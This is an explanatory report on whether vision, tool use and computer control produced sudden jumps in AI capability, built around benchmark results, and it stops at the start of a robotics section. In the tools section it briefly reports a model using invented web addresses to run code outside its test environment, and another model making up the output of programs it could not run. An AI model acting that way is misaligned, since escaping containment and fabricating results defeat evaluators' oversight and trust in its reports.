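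Pictures help a model predict the words that accompany them, and they help more as the training budget grows. In the experiment with blank pictures, models that could not see the pictures had 3.4% higher loss on those words at the smallest budget and 8.1% higher loss at a budget 24 times as large. The gap roughly followed a smooth curve. Performance on a particular task can still rise suddenly while loss changes smoothly, as the block towers show, but that rise happened in models with and without sight.

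### What text already teaches about the visible world

People often write about what they see, so a model trained on enough text learns a lot about the visible world before it receives a picture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), a study from Meta, separates this knowledge into two parts. The first is knowing what things look like, which depends on text that describes the visual world. A little of this text helps a great deal, but the benefit soon levels off. The second is the ability to reason about what a picture shows, which comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing and keeps improving with more training.

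The models with blank pictures fit this account. Their score on spatial questions rose from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest, without any real images. Kimi Team found something similar in the later stages of training, when text-only examples were enough to teach their model to use software tools on images. Adding human-designed visual examples made it worse at unfamiliar tasks. Their model had already seen many images by then, so the text-only result shows that skills transfer well between text and vision, but not that text alone is enough.

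All this limits how much sight can add. If text has already taught a model 80 of the 100 facts that a test covers, pictures can teach it at most 20 more. Animals that evolved eyes did not face this limit, because they had not already learned about the world from text.

It also explains why the access gain from adding sight can look so sudden. Models need relatively little visual training to do well on many visual tasks because they can already do much of the necessary reasoning. The bacteria that evolved to eat citrate had similarly lacked only a way to bring it into the cell.

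### Video models and the case for a larger effect

Models do not seem able to learn everything from text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3, a model that generates video, on "zero-shot" tasks, meaning tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. It could outline objects, detect edges, edit images, show how a tool would be used, complete symmetrical patterns and solve some mazes. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes later work in which video models outlined organs in CT scans and predicted how future scans would look.

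These abilities seriously challenge the idea that sight only lets a model read diagrams. One general training process produced many separate visual skills, much as training on text had produced many separate language skills. Tong and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in a controlled test where models predicted what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data worked better than doubling the navigation data. In another test, models still performed competitively when 99% of the navigation data was replaced with general data.

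But all of this is transfer from one visual task to another. A video model that solves a maze by drawing a path has gained an ability that a text model lacks, but nothing in these results suggests that it has become better at law, programming or proofs. Gains in non-visual fields like these matter most for a forecast of sudden general improvement.

A better argument is that vision may help more later. Tong and colleagues point out that good text is running out while video is plentiful, so video could sustain progress that would otherwise slow down. They also found that the need for visual data grows faster than the need for text as models get larger. By their estimate, the ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. Today's largest models may therefore have been trained on far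 too little visual data to show how much vision can help. This would be a delayed effect, like those in the history of life, but here developers can test the missing condition by training on much more video.

### Simple pictures that models misread

A model that accepts pictures may still see them badly. *Gym-V* (2026) describes a set of visual puzzles and games in which models learn by trial and error. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, a model that got only the picture made little progress, while one that also got a caption soon reached a nearly perfect score. Captions also helped with Minesweeper and with a game about crossing a frozen lake. Kimi Team report that their model sometimes ignored the picture altogether before they trained it specifically on problems that require vision.

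The encoder's design is one likely cause. Many encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, so their training does little to preserve details that captions leave out. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* notes that features learned this way miss fine visual detail. A caption might mention a maze but would rarely list its walls, and if the encoder discards information about the walls, the model can't reason about them.

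The longest-path puzzle separates seeing from reasoning unusually well. The model could solve it when given the caption, so the obstacle was its vision rather than its reasoning. A better encoder could therefore sharply raise scores on visual benchmarks, perhaps well above trend, without improving the model's reasoning.

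## How much does a model gain from running code and searching the web?

A model that misreads a picture can sometimes use tools to get around the problem, by writing a program that enlarges and measures the picture. Researchers had to train a second model without pictures to measure the effect of sight, but testers can measure the effect of tools by giving the same model the same questions with and without them.

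### One tool call

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give an example from competition mathematics. A polygon has m sides of one length and n sides of another, and all its corners lie on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. For how many pairs of m and n, each up to 100, can such a polygon exist? The model dealt with it as follows:

1. It reasoned in words until it had an equation that any such polygon must satisfy.
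2. It found no neat way to solve the equation, so it wrote a short Python program to test all 10,000 pairs, with markers to label the program as code.
3. Outside software recognised the markers and ran the program.
4. The software added the program's output, the number 940, to the end of the text.
5. The model continued from this longer text and gave 940 as its answer.

A web search works the same way, except that the model sends a query and gets back a list of pages or a passage from one of them. The model can repeat this cycle many times. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 128 calls per problem, and their software kept the results of earlier programs in memory so that later programs could use them.

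### Twenty times the training compute

Ten extra points on an arithmetic test and ten extra points on a history quiz may represent very different advances. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much more training would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

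compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the training compute a model without the tool would need to match the score of the model with it. If a model with a search engine does as well as a tool-free model that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model from 2023 with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training took about 1.5 × 10^22 calculations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so:

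C′ ÷ C > (3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20

This is a lower bound, because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than only matching it. On a set of question-answering tests, the gain was at least 7. On translation there was no significant gain, even though Toolformer could call a translation system.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to answer questions with a web browser, has a figure of about 13. This comes from a comparison in which training on eight times as many examples of people using the browser improved performance more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters did. Every model in the comparison already had the browser, so the figure measures the gain from more practice with it rather than from access to it. On a test of truthfulness, WebGPT's figure was above 220, but there the model also wrote several answers and a second model picked the best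 one.

These gains were cheap. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute for Toolformer and about 0.01% for WebGPT.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. More training improves almost everything a model does, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. The gain for a model that looked up similar passages as it wrote ranged from 43 on one collection of text to almost nothing on two others.

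The ratio also depends on how much extra compute improves scores on the test. Suppose a tool adds 5 points to a score. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is about 3. If every tenfold increase adds only 1 point, the gain is 100,000. The measure can't be applied to an access gain, where no model could do the task without the tool, however much compute was used.

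Toolformer's comparison with GPT-3 shows that tools let a small model overtake a large, older one, at least on some tests. A factor of 20 would equal a little over two years of growth if training compute grew fourfold a year, so the result might look like a large jump above trend. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and much stronger models existed by the time Toolformer appeared, so the comparison doesn't show that tools raised the best performance available at the time. The two models also come from different families with different training data, so tools may not account for the whole difference.

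### What a tool makes possible

Lin and Xu proved that a tool can do more than save compute. They counted a worked solution as reachable if a model could produce it with at least some minimum probability. For some problems, a model with a tool can reach solutions that the same model cannot reach by writing text alone.

The proof uses an imaginary box that returns a random string of m bits (zeros and ones) for every new input, and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access to the box can send it an input and read the answer. A model without access has to guess all m bits, so:

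probability of the solution without the tool = probability with the tool × 2^(−m)

With 10 bits, the tool makes the solution about a thousand times as likely. With 27 bits, roughly the information in an eight-digit number, it makes the solution about 134 million times as likely. With enough bits, the text-only model's probability of producing the solution falls below any minimum one chooses. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to web search. If a company published an eight-digit sales figure yesterday, a model that has never seen it can look it up but can't work it out.

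Lin and Xu's second theorem covers ordinary, non-random calculations, which a text-only model could in principle do step by step in words. A program that checks every number in a range takes a few dozen tokens to write, however long the range is. Doing the same in words takes at least one token per number, so checking every number up to 10 million takes at least 10 million tokens. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic let its newest model work with at most 1 million tokens of text at a time. A higher limit would allow larger calculations, but some would always exceed it.

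Both theorems show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Contest problems rarely depend on random bits. Also, the second theorem is about methods, and a problem that one method can't solve may be solvable by another. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time would take far too much text, but the formula n(n + 1) ÷ 2 gives the total, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line.

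The proofs also assume that a model with a tool can always ignore it and do exactly what it would have done without it. In practice, models have to learn to use tools, and that training can change how they reason without tools.

### 256 attempts at each problem

To find out how much tools matter on real problems, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with Python. They tested it on the AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level questions.

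Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A tool that only prevented careless mistakes would help a lot on a single attempt but much less over 256 attempts, since the text-only model would probably avoid the mistake at least once.

| Problems | Attempts at each | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
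| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 8 | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On AIME 2025 the gap shrank to 10 points, or three problems. On the harder set it barely shrank, and the model with Python solved as many problems in 8 attempts as the text-only model did in 256. Of the problems in this set, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Python seems to have helped the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, as well as avoid mistakes.

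Running code seems to help with more than calculation. Lin and Xu had another AI model rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm. The advantage was largest on the most suitable problems, but it was still about 9 points over 256 attempts on those that depend mainly on mathematical insight. In one of these, the model used Python to test special cases and then looked for an algebraic proof. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that their model used code more often to explore a problem than to get the arithmetic right.

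The comparison is not perfectly matched. The model with Python had extra training on mathematics problems, while Lin and Xu describe the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B. Earlier research had found that such training on text alone improves a model's first attempts but can reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts, so it probably doesn't explain the gap at 256 attempts. The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may matter more. It favours Python for the reason given in the second theorem, and the text-only model might have solved more problems with a higher limit.

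### Learning to use Python

Simply offering a model a tool can make it perform worse. Cheng and colleagues told a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters that it could run Python. Its score on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard contest problems, fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, even though it made almost no calls to Python. The instructions about the tool apparently disrupted its reasoning. A related model that does not reason at length made 1.4 calls per attempt, and its score fell from 51.3% to 39.5%.

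Cheng and colleagues then trained models to use Python, first on worked solutions from a stronger model and later by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics tournament.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training, without Python | 68.8% |
| Before training, with Python | 58.3% |
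| After copying solutions to randomly chosen problems | 69.6% |
| After copying solutions to problems where Python had helped the stronger model | 75.0% |
| The same, with text-only solutions added and very long ones removed | 82.5% |
| After trial and error as well | 86.7% |

Every version but the first had access to Python. Access alone lowered the score by about 10 points, and training then raised it by 28. The tournament has few problems, so the smaller changes in the table could be partly luck, but the overall increase is too large to be luck.

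Progress during training was also uneven. A larger model first learned to make many tool calls, and its accuracy fell as it wasted them on repeated checks and dead ends. Accuracy rose once the calls began to return useful results. Similarly, the gene that let the bacteria in the citrate experiment take in citrate was of little use until later mutations refined it.

Running code more often does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Lin and Xu rewarded a model for using Python earlier in its reasoning, and its first Python call came about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000. The number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change significantly.

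This training can make a model worse at solving problems without the tool. When Cheng and colleagues trained the small model only on solutions that used Python, its score on BeyondAIME without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs it couldn't run and made up their output, and on 44% of attempts it ran out of space. Adding text-only solutions to the training raised the score to 49.0%.

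After the full training, both sizes of model improved on BeyondAIME even without Python. The larger one rose from 65.9% to 71.0%, and to 82.5% with Python. The gain without Python might be positive spillover, but the training also included text-only solutions and difficult new problems, either of which could have caused it. With Python, the larger model also improved on science questions and programming, although it had trained only on mathematics. The habit of using the tool can therefore carry over to other subjects, which is useful but different from becoming better at tasks that don't need the tool.

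### The same models with and without tools in 2026

Developers now routinely train the highest-scoring models to use tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its September model, includes five tests that the company ran with and without tools. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

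| Test | What the model has to do | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer expert-level questions | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| ArXivMath | find answers from recent mathematics research | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GDP.pdf | answer professional questions about documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Chartography | read specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.437 | 0.843 |

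The BenchCAD score measures how much the model's part overlaps with the real one, and 1 is a perfect match.

On the first three tests, the model now scores as well, or nearly as well, without tools as with them. On ArXivMath, tools helped it answer only 5 more of the 196 questions correctly. The questions are based on research results, but each has a definite final answer, and the model can evidently reach most of these answers by reasoning in words. Some of the source papers may also have been in its training data, which would raise its scores both with and without tools.

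Tools make a much larger difference on the two visual tests. On Chartography the model could crop the image and analyse it with code, and on BenchCAD it could check its work visually. Both tools help a model that sees poorly, so better vision should make them less necessary. That seems to have happened quickly with charts. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the next model scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools. Within about ten weeks, a better model had achieved without tools most of the improvement that had previously required them.

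More models have scores on Humanity's Last Exam. CodingFleet, a software company's blog, reproduces figures that Anthropic published in June. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for its own model, and the web page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Anthropic's April results for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
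|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools tend to add less to models that already do well without them, perhaps because those models have less to look up, though Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. Part of the apparent decline in gains comes from stricter testing. Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, three times as many as Fable 5.1. In September, Anthropic also stopped models from opening web addresses that had not already come up in the conversation, because it had found that a model could use invented addresses to run code outside the test environment. Tools added 7.7 points to the score of the same model, Claude Fable 5, in the June figures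 and 6.0 in the September ones.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how far the tools raised performance above trend. Between April and September, the tool-free score of Anthropic's strongest models rose 4.1 points, from 56.8% to 60.9%. The tools added another 4.1 points in September, so they were worth about five months of progress. A trend based on two models is very uncertain, but the gain is clearly equivalent to months of progress rather than decades. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, compared with 65.6% for Fable 5.1. Both models could search the web and run code, so this larger rise did not come from gaining those abilities.

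### Work that needs a tool

Many valuable tasks cannot be done without tools. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific tasks that a model carries out by running commands on a computer, and hidden tests then check the files it produces. A model that could only write text could not produce those files, so a model's entire score on the benchmark is a gain from access to tools.

But most of the improvement on this benchmark came after models could already run commands. Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and all three had this ability. The score tripled within months because the models got better at using the computer, at science, or both. This is very fast progress, but we have no earlier trend for models without tools, so we can't tell whether tools sped it up.

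If tools speed up progress, scores with tools should rise faster than scores without them as models improve. Anthropic's September results allow a small check, since they give scores with and without tools for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on four tests.

| Test | Gain from tools, Fable 5 | Gain from tools, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.0 points | 4.1 points |
| GDP.pdf | 4.4 points | −0.3 points |
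| Chartography | 47.6 points | 43.6 points |
| BenchCAD | 0.299 | 0.406 |

The gain grew only on BenchCAD, perhaps because the later model had become better at checking and correcting its own designs. It shrank on the other benchmarks, which looks more like a one-time improvement that later models partly make unnecessary than a lasting change in the rate of progress. However, this comparison covers only two models from one company, and scores that are already high have less room to rise.

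Switching off the tools for a test also doesn't remove what a model learned by practising with them. If that practice improved its general reasoning, its score without tools would rise too, and the gap between its scores with and without tools would understate their effect. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to train one model with tools and an otherwise identical one without them, as they did with real and blank pictures.

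## Did control of a mouse and keyboard arrive suddenly?

A model that can look at a screen and click can use almost any program written for people, including programs that can't accept commands from other software. Computer control may therefore be the broadest new way of acting that language models have gained. Its test scores are also unusually well documented, starting before AI companies offered it as a feature.

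### One screenshot at a time

Suppose a user asks a model to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The model and the software around it go through a loop:

1. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction.
2. The model decides what to do next and writes a command, such as a click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top.
3. The software carries out the command.
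4. The software takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished, gives up or runs out of steps.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes two difficulties in having a model use a computer. The model needs training to count pixels accurately, or it clicks in the wrong place. It also receives a series of screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

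OSWorld is the standard test of computer control. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented 369 tasks on computers running Linux, such as deleting a website's cookies or updating a spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. Testers often leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, which leaves 361. A script checks the computer's final state, so the model can take any route to the result. Computer science students who had never seen the tasks or the software completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the median task took them just under two minutes.

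The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.2% of the tasks, working from a text list of the windows and buttons without screenshots. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.8%.

Models could already use a mouse, very badly, before any company advertised the ability. In October 2024, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% from screenshots, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. Anthropic had trained the model on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. But the ability came after a long period of trial and error, so the launch looked more sudden to outsiders than to Anthropic.

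Anthropic did not expect learning computer use to improve a model's other abilities much. It described computer use as mainly a way for a model to apply abilities it already had. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 33.4% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, but it had been upgraded in other ways too, so the gain is not evidence that learning to use a mouse and keyboard made it a better programmer.

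### From 12% to 90%

The table lists record scores on OSWorld. Most of the results from July 2025 on come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. OpenAI reported GPT-5.4's score itself.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, with a text description of the screen | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
| July 2025 | Agent S2.5, using OpenAI's o3 | 56.0% |
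| October 2025 | Agent S3, using GPT-5 and choosing among ten attempts | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the same way | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% |

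The first two scores are not strictly comparable with the rest, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official page, announced a major revision in July 2025. After that, the record rose very fast but unevenly, gaining 34 points in a year, or almost 3 a month. The biggest rise between scores in the table, from 56.0% to 69.9%, took just over two months, more than twice the average pace. But other systems set records of 60.8% and 63.4% in between, so no new record beat the previous one by more than 7 points. Agent S3 reached 69.9% only by choosing among ten attempts at each task, and it scored 62.6% with a single attempt.

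The record also mixes single models with elaborate scaffolds. Anthropic's own models, tested on the revised tasks without a special scaffold, form a more consistent series. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in May, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in September. The last gain was 19 points. At the earlier pace of about 3 points a month, the score would have reached about 57% by September, 6 points lower than it did. That difference equals about two months of progress, and a trend drawn through two models could easily be off by that much.

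### One company's leap

In March 2026, OpenAI reported a much bigger increase, from 47.3% for GPT-5.2 to 75.0% for GPT-5.4. It called GPT-5.4 its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. Someone who followed only OpenAI's main models would have seen a new way of acting arrive with a 28-point gain.

Across all companies, the record rose from 74.5% to 75.0%, a difference of about two of the test's 361 tasks. GPT-5.2 had been far behind the best systems, and GPT-5.4 caught up with them.

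Even OpenAI's own rise from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4 was less sudden than it looks. GPT-5.3-Codex, released between them, originally scored 64.7%, but it scored 74.0% when OpenAI tested it again with a setting that kept screenshots at full resolution. GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher. The setting therefore accounts for about a third of the total rise, though GPT-5.2 might also have scored higher with full-resolution screenshots. Xie and colleagues had found in 2024 that shrinking the screenshots made GPT-4 with vision less successful.

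GPT-5.4's improvement was also narrow. Its score rose only from 65.4% to 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a test of browser use in which the model can read a page's underlying code as well as look at the page. The biggest gain was on the test where the model had to rely most on what it saw.

An earlier result shows even more clearly how much depended on clicking in the right place. In the official July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the right spot on the screen. Evidently, o3 could plan many tasks that it could not carry out alone.

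### What OSWorld measures

Part of the rise in OSWorld scores may come from models' older ability to run code rather than from better use of the mouse. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found that about 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands or short Python programs. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of code instead of the many clicks a person would need.

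The tasks have also changed. The developers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and had altered about 10% of them again by the time of Epoch AI's review. If they fixed tasks that had been impossible, scores would rise without any improvement in the models. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time. Some instructions are so ambiguous that the hardest part is guessing what the user meant.

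Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors, so the difference between scores of 86% and 90% may mean very little. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 57 OSWorld attempts that the scripts had marked as failures and found that ten of the verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases the model had completed the task in a way the script did not recognise, and in two the task itself was broken. One of the broken tasks called for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. Dong and colleagues did not check attempts marked as successes, so some of those verdicts may be wrong too. Epoch AI gives the example of a task to zoom out "a little bit", which a model could pass by shrinking a spreadsheet until it was unreadable.

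These problems make it hard to say exactly how far computer control has advanced, but the wrong verdicts and later edits affect too few tasks to explain most of the rise since July 2025.

### Ten steps in a row

A task on a computer usually fails if one necessary step goes wrong and the model doesn't correct it. If each step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

chance of completing the task = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

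A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a ten-step task only about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step therefore takes the model from failing almost every ten-step task to completing most of them.

In the next table, a hypothetical model halves its error rate every six months, and nothing else changes.

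| Months | Errors per step | Ten-step tasks completed | 300-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| 12 | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| 18 | 4% | 66% | 0% |
| 24 | 2% | 82% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| 36 | 0.5% | 95% | 22% |
| 42 | 0.25% | 98% | 47% |

The same steady improvement would look different depending on the length of the tasks tested. Someone who tested only ten-step tasks would report a breakthrough in the first year and a slowdown in the third, while someone who tested only 300-step tasks would see no progress for two years and then a breakthrough.

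OSWorld mostly tests short tasks. The median task needs six steps, and only about 5% need more than 50. The formula therefore predicts that scores will rise steeply and then level off while models still fail at longer tasks.

Real steps are not independent, and a model can often undo a mistake. The formula is best read as an explanation of how a smooth improvement in accuracy can produce a steep curve. It doesn't prove that the improvement was smooth, because a sudden gain in accuracy would also produce a steep curve.

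### Tasks that take people an hour or more

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a much longer test, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks each take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, and copying an employee's details from an old report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The model also has to notice that two records conflict and ask the user about it.

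The test has a full-completion score, which counts only tasks the model gets entirely right, and a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint the model passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The best system in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld.

The partial score provides a check on multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If a model passed each checkpoint 54.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 less than once in ten million tasks, but it passed them all in one task out of five. Successes and failures must therefore cluster, with the model doing some tasks almost perfectly and others badly.

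The main obstacle had shifted from using the mouse and keyboard to reasoning about what to do with them. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the models usually carried out individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Dong and colleagues similarly found that most genuine failures across five benchmarks came from poor planning or from not noticing that something had gone wrong.

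Models also differed in how much they used the mouse. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and other ways of working directly on files and programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these and working through the screen. Neither approach was enough for the longest tasks. In the paper's analysis by task length, none of the models shown completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes, though not all of them used the best settings.

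Later results are much higher. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists independent tests by a company that helped build the benchmark. Steel collects developers' figures and notes how they ran the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a partial score for the company's September 2026 model.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June version | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
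| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | independent run | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | independent run | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | another run at the same effort setting | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | modified tasks and grading | Steel |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | only tasks that work offline | OpenAI |
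| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | only tasks that work offline | Steel |

The best full-completion score roughly doubled within half a year, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points, and Steel warns that an August version of the benchmark changed both the tasks and the grading. Scores also depend on how many steps a model is allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps and 13% with a limit of 300. A tester who raised the limit between two models could easily mistake the effect of the extra steps for a jump in ability.

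OpenAI's comparison on the offline tasks shows the same pattern as in March. GPT-6 Astra's partial score was 6.9 points above that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 2.4 points above Claude Opus 5's. Astra improved far more on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only the ability to find the right spot on a screen. OpenAI's score on that test rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. Gains in this ability now seem to improve performance on whole tasks much less than they did for o3.

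### Still about two years behind?

METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine benchmarks to compare computer control with other abilities by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In software, mathematics and science, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

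A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take almost two years at one doubling every four months. METR estimated that computer use was behind by about that long. If mouse control had set off its own expansion in capability, the time horizon for computer use should have grown faster than the horizons for other kinds of tasks. It grew at a similar pace, which suggests that the same general improvements were driving all of them.

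METR considered its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain. It had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as it does in software, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The reason for the gap is also unclear. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that poor perception was one cause. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models did not need to see a web page because they could read its code.

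The later scores allow a rough update. If every task took the median time, METR's assumption would give this formula, where *s* is the share of tasks completed:

time horizon = median task time × 2^(ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ 0.6)

METR raises the human times for the original OSWorld because people failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The adjusted median is about 2.6 minutes, and the median for OSWorld 2.0 is about 96 minutes.

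| Model | Test | Full completion | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 35.8% | 1.3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 62.9% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld | 83.5% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 31.4–44.3% | 39–74 minutes |

The two estimates for Claude Opus 4.8 agree surprisingly well, so task length can account for nearly all of the difference between its scores of 83.5% and 20.6%. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the formula ignores how much task times vary. *OSWORLD 2.0* also notes that tasks people find easy are often hard for models, so the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

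The estimated horizon for computer use doubled about every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 by June 2026. The software horizon has recently grown at a similar pace, so the gap between the two has probably not closed much. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR distrusted its estimates above 16 hours. If the best models could handle software tasks of that length by mid-2026, the 20-minute horizon for computer use was still about 50 times shorter. Claude Opus 5's results suggest that computer use may have caught up somewhat since then, but its two runs differ too much to establish this.

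Self-driving cars show that exponential progress in controlling a machine can be much slower. Using data on Tesla's driving software, METR estimated one doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, that pace gives an eightfold improvement, while doubling every four months gives a more than 30,000-fold improvement.

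## Has robot control shown a sudden expansion of ability?

Unlike self-driving software, which has to keep a car from touching things, a household robot has to pick things up, fold them and put them away. Engineers used to program or train robots separately for each of these jobs, but since 2023 they have increasingly used one large model for many jobs. If getting a body causes a sudden expansion in ability, these models are the place to look for it.

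### From camera to motor

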